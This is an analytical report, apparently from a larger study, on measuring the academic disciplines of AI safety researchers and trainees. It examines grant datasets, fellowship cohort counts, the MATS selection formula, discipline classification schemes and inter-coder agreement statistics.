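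However, the funder also invited applications from people who had barely thought about these topics, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do good work. A physicist who had learned to train language models could have applied for most of the 21 areas. The list is therefore good evidence of which skills the funder wanted, but much weaker evidence of which fields the successful applicants had trained in.

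It also gives no amount for each area, so it cannot extend the 2024 figures by another year. Capability evaluations and governance each had their own request for proposals. If someone coded only the grants from the technical request, the share for evaluations would drop sharply from 2024 just because the funder had moved much of that work to a separate request. Some topics would also be hard to place in the old categories. For example, "interpretability benchmarks" could go under interpretability or benchmarks.

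The request covered only a small part of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking. Manifund put the funder's public AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, ten times the request's planned budget. Some of the money in this round would also not be assigned to a research area, because the funder was willing to give general support to existing organisations and start-up money to new academic laboratories.

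### A dataset of 79 large grants

A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety has wider coverage, including several governments and many private funders. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, publications and the founding of organisations. Each row gives the year, the actor, one of 18 research directions, the type of event, any amount, the source and the compiler's confidence in the entry. The compiler kept grants separate from donors' annual totals, venture investments and pledges to avoid counting the same dollars twice.

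The dataset's 79 grant entries total $763.6 million, an average of $9.7 million each. Manifund's Trace database has over 4,900 grants, so the dataset is missing most of the small grants to individuals, who might well bring unusual backgrounds. It is closer to a list of the field's largest awards, and some entries are announced budgets that governments may not have spent yet. Its itemised grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, total $176.8 million, but its annual totals for that funder add up to about $304.5 million. The breakdown by area therefore omits roughly two-fifths of Open Philanthropy's recorded giving.

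The breakdown also depends heavily on how government institutes are classified. The compiler coded the UK's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, as field-building, but coded the budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes as evaluations. The UK entry is £100 million, or $125 million at the compiler's exchange rate. The last column of the table moves it to evaluations to match the other two.

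| Research area | $ millions | Share | Share with UK taskforce under evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-building | 326.1 | 42.7% | 26.3% |
| Evaluations | 96.7 | 12.7% | 29.0% |
| Interpretability | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All other research areas | 256.2 | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| No specific area | 83.6 | 10.9% | 10.9% |

This change alone makes evaluations the largest category. Neither choice is obviously right, since a government institute hires staff, runs tests, advises ministers and gives grants. The Alignment Project, whose 60 grants cover many topics, accounts for most of the rest of the $159 million that the compiler recorded for the UK institute.

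About $76 million of the $96.7 million for evaluations comes from four government bodies, in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Only $1.5 million comes from Open Philanthropy, although Berger says it spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks in 2024 alone. The total therefore includes some money that governments will spend on other things and omits much of what Open Philanthropy spent on evaluations.

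The dataset also gives yearly figures for governance, which rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023, with the biggest increases in the last two years. The compiler calls this a 46-fold rise and connects it with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But in 2019, a year missing from these figures, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The 2020 figure is too small to include a yearly share of that grant.

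Spreading the $55 million evenly over 2019 to 2023 adds $11 million to each year. The totals become $12.5 million for 2020 and $29.4 million for 2023, so governance funding grows by a factor of 2.4 between those years instead of 12. Funding still rises steeply from 2018, but much of the rise now comes in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT could have affected it. This makes a big difference to anyone estimating when lawyers and political scientists entered the field.

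The series for technical safety has a similar problem at its start. Open Philanthropy's total rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 figure was one general-support grant to OpenAI. The series also has a break at its end, because the 2024 figure came from a different source and method than the earlier ones. For 2024 the compiler used about $28 million from the grants database, which is probably the same incomplete total that the analyst published in October of that year. The compiler noted the change and the funder's own estimate of about $50 million, but the chart alone shows a much steeper fall than there was.

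### Is interpretability really so poorly funded?

The strangest figure in the dataset is the roughly $1 million in grants for interpretability, which seems far too little for an area that many laboratories and companies work on. The compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar, and took this as a sign that funding lags behind scientific interest.

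Open Philanthropy's grants alone show that the figure is too low. The table lists eight whose titles or descriptions mention interpretability or the interpretation of language models. The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* and *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and from two Longterm Wiki pages that copy its records, *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* and *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*.

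| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 |
| Northeastern University (2024) | $1,095,017 |
| Stanford University | $743,500 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 |
| Northeastern University (2022) | $562,128 |
| Leap Labs | $230,000 |
| Northeastern University (2023) | $116,072 |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 |
| Total | $6,195,990 |

These eight grants total about six times the dataset's figure. The largest, from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI, pays for four years of work by Nora Belrose and assistants. The table leaves out grant funding to the nonprofit FAR.AI for work with the researcher Alex Tamkin. Open Philanthropy lists a $50,000 grant and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research* lists one for $100,000, but these may be two versions of the same grant. The true total is probably higher, since Open Philanthropy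 also mentions an earlier grant to the Northeastern group in April 2022.

The first reason for the low figure is that the compiler left out several grants identifiable from their titles. This is separate from the issue of general support. Counting $6.2 million for interpretability reduces the gap between papers and money from a factor of 37 to about 6.

General support accounts for some of the remaining gap, though it is harder to say how much. Redwood Research received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, plus $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund. The compiler counts this as AI control funding because Redwood is now best known for that work. But by the compiler's own account, Redwood had a formal control agenda only by 2023, and in 2022 its researchers were publishing on interpretability. Coding an organisation's old grants by its current specialty overstates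 past funding for the newer area and understates it for the older one.

Open Philanthropy gave $1,557,000 to Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. The compiler counts papers on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind much of Timaeus's work, as interpretability. By that rule the grant would count as interpretability too, and it is larger than the dataset's entire total for that area. But its title is "Operating Expenses", so a coder who relied on titles would miss it.

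The largest of these mixed grants went to FAR.AI in September 2025. It gives the organisation $28,675,000 over three years to expand its technical research team, start an internship and fellowship program, and set up a governance team, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant is slightly larger than the total the analyst found for technical safety in the first ten months of 2024. Counting all of it under research, training or governance would be wrong, and the public record does not give the amount for each.

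The money for Redwood in 2021 and 2022, together with the Timaeus and FAR.AI grants, comes to about $57 million. If a tenth of it paid for interpretability, the area's total would rise from $6.2 million to about $12 million. If half did, the total would be about $35 million, close to the $38 million that would give interpretability the average number of papers for its funding. Half is probably too high, since FAR.AI and Redwood both do a lot of other work. Even so, the claim that funding for interpretability lags far behind scientific interest depends more on assumptions about general support than on the grants coded as interpretability.

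Interpretability still looks like a small recipient of grants. The $35 million would be less than 5% of a total as large as the dataset's, well behind field-building and evaluations. This is partly because interpretability also gets money from other sources. The startup Goodfire raised $50 million from investors for interpretability, which the compiler rightly excluded from the grant totals, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers. Low grant funding is therefore poor evidence that few people work on interpretability or that those who do are short of money.

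A coder could improve on a single label for each grant by dividing general support according to the recipient's staff or spending in each area, using its accounts or annual reports for the years the grant covers. Staff time would be the better guide to people and their disciplines, since spending also includes computing. A coder could instead keep general support as a separate category and publish the area shares with and without it, which is less informative but requires no guesses about what each organisation did.

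Regranting needs different treatment, because the final recipients may not work for the organisation that received the money. FAR.AI uses a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. It lists their projects in *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*. One is Nicholas Tomlin's project at the University of California, Berkeley, on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human. Someone coding only Open Philanthropy's records would see a large grant to FAR.AI but not Tomlin's project.

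## What have training programs reported about the people they admit?

Training programs receive much of the grant money described above. They ask applicants for a CV or an account of their background, so they could count trainees' fields of study directly instead of guessing from a grant's title, but few publish such a count. Most report what level of degree their trainees had, what they worked on during the program, or just that they came from many disciplines.

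### PIBBSS's count of its first cohort

PIBBSS is the main exception. In its account of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS gave an approximate number of fellows for each group of fields.

| Background | Fellows (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, including philosophy of science | 5 | 25% |
| Physics, biophysics and complex systems | 4 | 20% |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 | 20% |
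| Biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics | 3 | 15% |
| Economics | 2 | 10% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 5% |
| Computational social science | 1 | 5% |

These are the counts behind the effective number of 5.6 fields given earlier, which falls to 3.5 with broader groups.

The groups add up to 20, so PIBBSS seems to have put each fellow in only one, although a biophysicist could reasonably go under physics or biology. Each fellow makes up 5% of the cohort, so classifying one person differently can change the results noticeably. If one of the four fellows in the brain-science group had taken a degree in computer science before moving into cognitive modelling, coding by first degree would give 5% computer scientists instead of none, and the effective number would rise to 6.1.

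PIBBSS also reported that it was particularly good at attracting applicants from philosophy, physics and brain science. These three groups supplied 13 of the 20 fellows. It did "okay but not great" with biology and computational social science, and worst with the theoretical social sciences, such as legal and political theory, institutional economics and analytical sociology. The two economists in the table need not contradict this, because "economics" covers both people who study institutions and people who build mathematical models of markets.

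PIBBSS based this judgment on its applicant pool, so the shortage of legal and political theorists began before selection. Better outreach would probably help more than changing how reviewers read applications. However, PIBBSS did not report how many people applied from each field, so the few legal theorists who applied may also have been accepted at a lower rate than the philosophers.

### Later PIBBSS cohorts

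The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows, but its organisers, Nora and Dusan, gave no breakdown by field. They reported that the fellows had about three years more research experience on average than the first cohort, and that the typical fellow was near the end of a PhD or already a postdoctoral researcher. Most projects concerned natural rather than social systems. The organisers explained that they had made more headway with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. One fellow, an assistant professor of law, worked on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

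The list of projects shows some of the other backgrounds. Matthew Lutz, for example, used earlier research on the collective behaviour of army ants to study what groups of language models might do. Other projects don't show a background, because people from almost any quantitative field could have done them. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, for instance, tested whether language models could recognise their own text and criticised a benchmark for ethical behaviour.

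In 2024 the fellowship shrank to 12 people. PIBBSS reported that more of the projects dealt with present-day machine-learning systems than in 2023, and it planned a better balance of technical and theoretical work for later cohorts. By research area, PIBBSS was becoming more like MATS, but the fellows' backgrounds may have changed much less. Matthew A. Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which are used to break down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The cohort also included Shaun Raviv, who spent the fellowship preparing for journalism about AI safety and would be hard to place in any of the seven groups from 2022.

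By mid-2026 the program had more than 73 alumni, according to PIBBSS's call for applications to its first winter fellowship, so the table for 2022 covers at most 27% of them. The call lists mathematics, linguistics, media studies, the humanities, and political and economic theory among the relevant fields. But such a list is poor evidence of who joined the program. In 2022 PIBBSS also listed economic, legal and political theory among the disciplines it wanted, then struggled to attract people from most of them.

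### Degrees and research topics at MATS

Rocket and colleagues describe the 63 scholars of MATS's winter 2023-24 program in far more detail than PIBBSS describes its fellows. They give scholars' test scores, their alternative plans for the winter and their mentors' ratings, but the section on education has only degree levels and no table of fields.

Even the figures for degree levels depend on who is counted. The summary says that 10% of MATS scholars had a PhD, while the main text says that 28% had one or were in a PhD program. The two figures are compatible and imply that, in a cohort of 63, about six scholars had a PhD and eleven or twelve were still working on one. But in a comparison with another program, choosing the second figure over the first could make MATS look almost three times as academic.

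Neither figure shows how many scholars came from outside machine learning, because both count a doctorate in philosophy the same as one in computer science. MATS told prospective applicants that its ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level, although some mentors would accept engineering experience instead. Most scholars therefore probably came from quantitative fields, but this guidance doesn't show the proportion from each.

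MATS published more about research topics. Rocket and colleagues found that 52% of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability. MATS staff later classified 44% of scholar research as interpretability, 18% as evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and 17% as oversight and control. The most likely reason for the gap is that a presentation can feature interpretability when its main subject is something else. For example, research that looks inside a model to detect when it is deceiving its users could count under interpretability in the first figure and under oversight in the second.

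Both figures support MATS's conclusion that interpretability took up too much of the program. They are much less useful for measuring the disciplinary mix, because interpretability attracts physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists as well as programmers.

### How the choice of mentors shapes the intake

Research topics affect which people MATS admits because the program chooses mentors before scholars. Its executive team reviews potential mentors and considers how much each one's research is likely to reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could open up a new approach. The team then gives each mentor a number of places based on how valuable one more scholar would be to that mentor. Finally, the program selects scholars according to the mentors' specifications.

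In winter 2023-24, 429 people applied, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, had a separate process in which he took 30 people into a month of remote training and chose 10 of them for the main program. One mentor's preferences therefore affected about a sixth of the cohort.

A new mentor can change a program's disciplinary mix even if the applicants stay the same. One MATS research stream applies singular learning theory to AI safety, and MATS lists mathematics and physics among the ideal backgrounds for that stream. If MATS moved ten places to it from a stream for experienced software engineers, the program would probably admit more mathematicians and physicists, even without deciding to favour them.

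For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of scholar research and increase oversight and control from 17% to 27%. In a hypothetical program, 30% of the scholars chosen by interpretability mentors are physicists or mathematicians, compared with 10% of those chosen by oversight and control mentors. Moving a tenth of all places from interpretability to oversight and control would lower the program's combined share of physicists and mathematicians by two percentage points.

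Admissions in governance also depended on mentors. Before its summer 2024 and winter 2024-25 programs, MATS approached 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security, and seven expressed interest. It had four governance mentors for the summer. MATS staff said the supply of mentors limited how far they could expand this work. Political scientists who wanted to join in those years might have found no suitable mentor, so a low share of them among the scholars would not show that MATS thought little of them.

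### The 2026 selection formula

Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants, but for summer 2026 MATS added a central review that came first. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of a larger analysis of that review, describes the steps. About 2,200 people applied, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and the roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores could apply to particular streams. The streams ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

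For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, the score combined research skills (R), technical execution (T) and soft skills (S):

Score = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

T = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The multiplier m depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams they want to join. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

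A hypothetical applicant can illustrate how much the multiplier matters. Out of 100, this person scores 80 for research skills, 60 for each kind of engineering, 90 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 0.50 × 60 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 90 = 66. Technical execution and soft skills together add 33.6 points to the final score, whatever the multiplier.

| Experience | Multiplier | Research skills after multiplier | Final score |
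|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 80 | 73.6 |
| Adjacent | 0.85 | 68 | 67.6 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 48 | 57.6 |

An applicant with the same ability scores 16 points lower if their experience is distant. Even a perfect 100 for technical execution would not make up the difference, because it would raise that applicant's score only to 69.5.

The multiplier is based on relevance to a stream, not on discipline. A physicist who has already published on interpretability could get the full 1.0 for an interpretability stream, while a computer scientist who has spent years on databases might get 0.60. The same person could also get different multipliers for different streams. MATS therefore doesn't take 40% off people's research scores for coming from other disciplines.

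The formula probably does favour machine-learning specialists in practice, since they are more likely to have direct experience of the work. The technical weights also favour them, because machine-learning engineering makes up 17.5% of the final score and mathematics only 7%. All else equal, an applicant with 90 for mathematics and 30 for machine-learning engineering scores 6.3 points lower than one with those marks reversed. This is slightly more than the penalty for adjacent rather than direct experience in the example above.

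### Did the streams want what the formula rewarded?

The analysis also tested which scores predicted that a stream would rank an applicant. For the eight interpretability streams, mathematics was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 1.16, compared with 0.23 for machine-learning engineering. For control and oversight streams, software engineering and soft skills were the strongest predictors. The formula gave little weight to mathematics, so it could have excluded some mathematicians whom interpretability mentors would have wanted.

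That evidence is fairly thin. The interpretability streams ranked only 41 of their 604 applicants, and the calculation could use only 325 people with complete scores. It also covered only people who had reached the last stage, so it cannot show how the mentors would have ranked people the formula had removed. One of the stated takeaways also contradicts the analysis's own table. It describes the weight on mathematics in control streams as strongly negative, but the coefficient in the table is +0.15.

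The MATS (2026) analysis also found that scores on the CodeSignal programming test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the scholars. It recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. If the test favours people who trained in computer science, MATS may have been turning away applicants from other fields for little benefit. However, mentors could rate only the people who got in, most of whom had done well on the test, and a weak correlation is common in such a group even when a test measures something useful.

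These pages are hosted on Cloudflare Pages, a service anyone can use, rather than on MATS's own website. Their detailed use of application records from five cohorts suggests that the writer had access to MATS's internal data. *Summer 2026*, on MATS's website, confirms that the program has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that admissions has several stages, starting with a general application. This supports the outline, but the analysis is the only source for the weights and the multiplier.

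MATS has also been trying to attract people from other fields. In a call with a September 2026 deadline, it welcomed technical researchers without machine-learning experience and policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as nuclear policy and US-China relations. If the same formula still applied, technical applicants without machine-learning experience would score low on the most heavily weighted technical skill. The call could therefore broaden the applicant pool much more than it broadens the cohort.

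### Programs that publish degree levels, occupations or examples

ARENA, the machine-learning engineering course, had 571 applications for its eighth program in May and June 2026. ARENA reported that of the 26 people who completed it, 12 held or were studying for a PhD, eight a master's degree and six a bachelor's degree. It also reported that eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, eight were doctoral students, two were other full-time students, one was a software engineer, one worked in cybersecurity and six did something else.

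ARENA mentions epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics as examples of its participants' expertise but doesn't say how many participants come from each field. These fields could account for three participants or for most of those with doctorates. Participants' occupations don't show their fields either, because doctoral students could be studying anything and almost a quarter of the cohort is grouped under "other".

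ARENA reported that four of the 33 people selected for its fourth program, in 2024, had or were doing a PhD, and ten had more than four years' experience in software engineering. The share with or pursuing a doctorate rose from 12% in 2024 to 46% in 2026. ARENA says that it used to draw mainly on mid-career software engineers and that many of the 2026 participants were academics hoping to move into AI safety. This change could well have brought in more scientists from other fields, but the figures would look the same if the new doctoral students all came from machine-learning departments. The degree shares for 2024 also contain a small error, because 55%, 34% and 13% add up to 102%, which is more than rounding three figures can produce.

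The Anthropic Fellows program is much larger, with more than 200 participants since early 2025. Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and other quantitative backgrounds, and that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier machine-learning experience. It does not say how many came from each field. If only a tenth of the fellows were physicists, there would be at least 20 of them, as many as in PIBBSS's entire first cohort. The overall mix therefore depends more on the numbers that large programs have not published than on a small program's careful counts.

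Project descriptions are a weak substitute for a count of trainees' backgrounds. SPAR's mentors list the skills they want for each project, but SPAR told applicants in its spring 2026 call that many past mentees were accepted without meeting every requirement. The requirements therefore describe the mentors' ideal applicants, who may differ from the people admitted.

AI Safety Camp, which forms teams of newcomers around research projects, presents its results by topic. For its 2025 edition, it listed outputs and team members' names under headings such as "Stop/Pause AI". An earlier evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, came closer to describing participants' backgrounds. It traced the careers of 101 people from three camps and found 21 who published on AI for the first time afterwards. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields,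 it counted eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Arb Research must therefore have looked into the backgrounds of the 21, but it reported only the number of career changes, not the fields people had left.

Governance programs are often just as vague. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* says the fellows came from "a variety of disciplines" and then describes their projects. The biographies in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* are more useful because some name a degree. One fellow is an undergraduate in computer science and mathematics who studies how distributed training affects the governance of computing power.

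### Trainees who appear more than once

Even if every program published its fellows' fields, adding up the counts would count repeat fellows more than once. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the analysis of 647 alumni mentioned earlier, covers nine fellowships. Of its 139 repeat fellows, 80 had done another fellowship before the one Clay listed them under, and 72 had done one after. These add up to 152, so about 13 people must have done both, and therefore at least three fellowships each.

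Clay's table gives a rough but low estimate of how much the programs' class lists overlap. Its nine rows, one per program, add up to 665 alumni, 18 more than the total of 647, probably because some people appear under two programs. Clay also counted direct moves between programs, and the strongest links include 43 moves between pairs of these nine. Nine of the 43 were between GovAI and IAPS, an AI policy institute, but the IAPS row shows only four alumni who had done any other fellowship. Most people who attended both were probably listed only under GovAI, so the rows can't be treated as full class lists.

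Double counting repeat fellows inflates the number of trainees, but it changes the disciplinary shares only if repeat fellows have a different mix of backgrounds from the rest. In an invented example, 80% of Clay's 139 repeat fellows have a machine-learning background, compared with half of the other 508 people. Machine learning's true share is then 56%, but adding the class lists together gives 61% if every repeat fellow appears on exactly two of them.

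Removing duplicates requires names or some other identifier, which published totals for each field don't include. PIBBSS's table, for example, doesn't show which of its five philosophers later went to MATS. ARENA's 2026 figures have the same problem, since some of the eight people from AI safety work or fellowships had recently finished another program. Application records can also contain duplicates. MATS found between 3 and 24 duplicate identifiers within each cohort in the data behind its selection analysis, not counting people who applied again in a later year.

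Clay's dataset avoids much of this because it starts from individual people, but it covers only those who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS reported 446 fellows over four years in its call for summer 2026 applicants, and Clay's 218 MATS profiles are about 49% of that total. Clay's 31 PIBBSS profiles are about 42% of the 73 alumni that PIBBSS reported in mid-2026. Coverage was probably higher when Clay collected the profiles, because both programs' totals likely include people who joined later.

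The dataset may miss more alumni from some disciplines than from others. Someone who has left academia for industry has more reason to keep a LinkedIn profile up to date than a philosopher applying for university posts. Clay also warns that people are less likely to list less competitive programs, which would hide some repeat fellowships.

The dataset does not yet include a breakdown by discipline. Clay lists academic background as an open question and suggests comparing the paths that people with computer science and policy degrees take through the fellowships. LinkedIn profiles usually show what a person studied, so much of the data needed should be available. Clay offers the raw data on request, but each person who asks needs approval because the profiles contain personal information.

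## How is a discipline assigned, and how often is the label wrong?

To measure the disciplinary mix of Clay's profiles or a funder's grant list, someone has to assign each record to a discipline. Two people who follow different rules can get very different shares from the same records, even if neither makes a mistake.

Under a strict rule, a coder assigns a discipline only if the grant's title names one or names a method that clearly belongs to one. Only two of the 25 Open Philanthropy grants described earlier qualify: the University of Texas award for complexity theory and the University of Illinois award for zero-knowledge proofs. A looser rule would also put benchmarks, hackathons and technical bootcamps under computer science, and governance, policy and advocacy under political science.

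| Rule | Computer science | Political science | No discipline | Computer science's share of coded grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 23 | 100% |
| Loose | 9 | 6 | 10 | 60% |

The looser rule codes more of the grants, but only by treating research areas as disciplines.

Neither rule can code general support, such as the $1.6 million for SeedAI or the $3.0 million for GovAI. Two other grants, $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley and $59,400 to the nonprofit Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, have only "InterACT Lab" as their title. Coding by type of recipient would put these two grants in different categories even though they fund the same laboratory. It would be better to look up the laboratory's department and use it to code both. Grants for which a search finds nothing should be coded "unknown", and that category's share should be published alongside the others.

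### Coding five biographies

Fellowship biographies usually contain more information than grant titles, but a single biography often suggests several disciplines. The five people below are listed on ERA's alumni page (B and C) or in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (A, D and E).

| Person | First degree listed | Highest degree | Latest job or research role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer engineering | Bioengineering | Led a consortium's computational unit |
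| B | Psychology | History | Technical research on language models |
| C | Biology | Medical informatics | AI and biosecurity policy |
| D | Computer science and AI | Physics of complex systems | European AI policy |
| E | Physics and mathematics | Software engineering | Software engineering |

Even this table required some judgment. Person A's biography doesn't mention a bachelor's degree, so the first degree listed is a master's. Person B's gives no dates or degree levels, so putting psychology before history is an assumption. Person E is still studying for the master's in software engineering.

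The next table groups the five people into broad fields. Computing includes computer engineering, software engineering and medical informatics, and natural science includes mathematics.

| Field | By first degree | By highest degree | By latest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Natural science | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Social science and policy | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Engineering | 0% | 20% | 0% |
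| Humanities | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Effective number of fields | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Computing has the same share by first degree (A and D) as by highest degree (C and E), but the people are different. No one is classed as a natural scientist if the coder goes by latest job. Five people are far too few to estimate anything about fellows in general, but they show that the choice of rule can matter as much as any plausible difference between two cohorts.

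Highest degree is probably the best single choice for researchers, since people mostly learn to do research during a doctorate. It works less well for someone who took a short master's in computer science to move into AI. One person's ERA biography mentions a bachelor's degree in physics, while their later IAPS biography mentions a master's in computer science and leaves out the physics. A coder would therefore label this person a physicist from one page and a computer scientist from the other.

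The latest job is the riskiest of the three to use, because many fellows already work in AI safety when they apply. Person B's latest role was research on language models, which doesn't show what discipline B came from. A coder who uses jobs should take the last one before the person entered AI safety.

Missing degree subjects also bias the result. Seven of the 28 IAPS biographies don't name the subject of any degree. Six of the seven belong to senior fellows, and most of those six made their careers in government, diplomacy or the military. Leaving out all seven people would remove six of the ten senior fellows and make the cohort look younger and more technical than it was.

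### One label or several

Some people don't fit one label under any rule. One fellow in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* has master's degrees in both computer science and psychology and is doing a PhD across the departments of psychology and engineering. Another has degrees in electrical engineering and law. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* includes a practising doctor with a PhD in computational neuroscience.

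A coder can choose one label for such people, give them every label that applies, or use fractional counting, which divides each person equally among their labels. Ranka, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) discuss the same choice for research grants in *Using Artificial Intuition in Distinct, Minimalist Classification of Scientific Abstracts*. Their example is a biometrics award, which a funder would count twice if it listed the full amount under both biology and data science. Counting half under each would avoid this. They prefer a new "biometrics" label for the whole award, partly because funding agencies usually put one manager in charge of each award.

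If each of the five people above gets a label for both of their degrees, the results are as follows.

| Field | All labels | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | 40% |
| Natural science | 60% | 30% |
| Engineering | 20% | 10% |
| Social science | 20% | 10% |
| Humanities | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 200% | 100% |

The first column is useful for showing what share of people have at least some training in a field. But its figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as a disciplinary mix or used to calculate an effective number of fields. Fractional counting avoids that problem, but dividing each person equally between fields is arbitrary. A five-year doctorate in physics and a one-year master's in computing each count as half. Fractional counting also gives the same result for ten people who all trained in both physics and computing as for five physicists and five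 programmers, though the two groups would probably do quite different research.

Ranka and colleagues' solution also has a drawback. Every new combined label adds a category, and Jost showed that splitting categories raises the effective number even if the people stay the same.

Giving a paper several labels can inflate totals on a large scale. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, runs a Research Almanac that usually counts an article toward its three highest-scoring academic subjects. ETO's *Documentation* warns that this tends to increase the total for each subject. Even a paper that belongs entirely to computer science usually gets two more subjects, so a study of AI safety based on these counts would overcount subjects such as biology or economics.

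### A standard classification

Using an existing list of disciplines saves a coder from inventing one and makes the results easier to compare. Governments often use the OECD's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* (2015), which has six broad fields and 42 sub-fields. The OECD designed it to divide up research spending and staff, primarily by the content of the research, so a coder who applies it to people's degrees is using it for a different purpose. It also has no coding index, the alphabetical list of topics that would show a coder where to put "interpretability".

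The six broad fields are of little use for the dispute between MATS and PIBBSS because computer science, mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology all fall under natural sciences. The eight fellows in PIBBSS's first cohort whom it listed under physics, biology and chemistry would be in the same broad field as a cohort made up entirely of machine-learning specialists.

The sub-fields separate these disciplines but create other problems. OECD's *The Revised Field of Science and Technology Classification* (posted in 2018) lists all the sub-fields as they were before the 2015 update, which mostly changed names. The table applies the classification's rules to several AI safety topics.

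| Topic | Where the rules point | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control, evaluations | Computer and information sciences | No separate place for machine learning |
| Verifying what AI chips are doing | Electrical engineering | Hardware is separate from other computing |
| Social effects of AI systems | Media and communications | Not grouped with sociology or political science |
| How people rely on AI advice | Psychology | Includes all "human - machine relations" |
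| Ethics of AI | Unclear | Philosophy excludes ethics tied to a specific sub-field |
| Agent foundations | Mathematics or philosophy | No rule for choosing |

Neuroscience comes under basic medicine, so several of PIBBSS's brain scientists would be counted as medical researchers. Cognitive science isn't on the list. Biophysics counts as biology, whereas PIBBSS put it with physics.

Other classifications handle AI somewhat better. The publications database Dimensions uses Australian and New Zealand codes, which include one for artificial intelligence, and gives each paper up to two (*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, 2025). This would at least separate machine learning from the rest of computing. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that general classifications are badly suited to AI because they follow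 traditional disciplines, which AI cuts across. This is a serious drawback for finding AI papers, but it matters less for measuring backgrounds, since most people still take their degrees in traditional disciplines. A reasonable compromise would be to use the OECD's sub-fields for degrees, add a separate category for machine learning, and record research areas in another column.

### How often do two coders agree?

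The usual way to test a coding scheme is to have two people apply it separately and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one category is much larger than the others. For example, two coders might sort the same 100 grants and each label 80 of them "machine learning".

| | Coder B: machine learning | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: machine learning | 70 | 10 | 80 |
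| Coder A: other | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 grants, which sounds good. But if both had handed out the same labels at random, they would have chosen "machine learning" together 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "other" together 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. They would have agreed on 68% without reading a single title. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders beat this:

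κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, coder B agreed on only ten of the 20 grants that coder A put in another discipline. Any estimate of how much money goes to economists or philosophers depends on those 20 grants.

Kappa depends on the mix of categories as well as on the coders' skill. With an even split between the two categories, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. It is therefore best to publish both percent agreement and kappa, along with the table of agreements and disagreements.

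Studies with similar raw agreement can have very different kappas. In *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, two reviewers sorted 262 papers by main subject and agreed on 86.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.812. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers, raw agreement was 84.7% but kappa was only 0.12.

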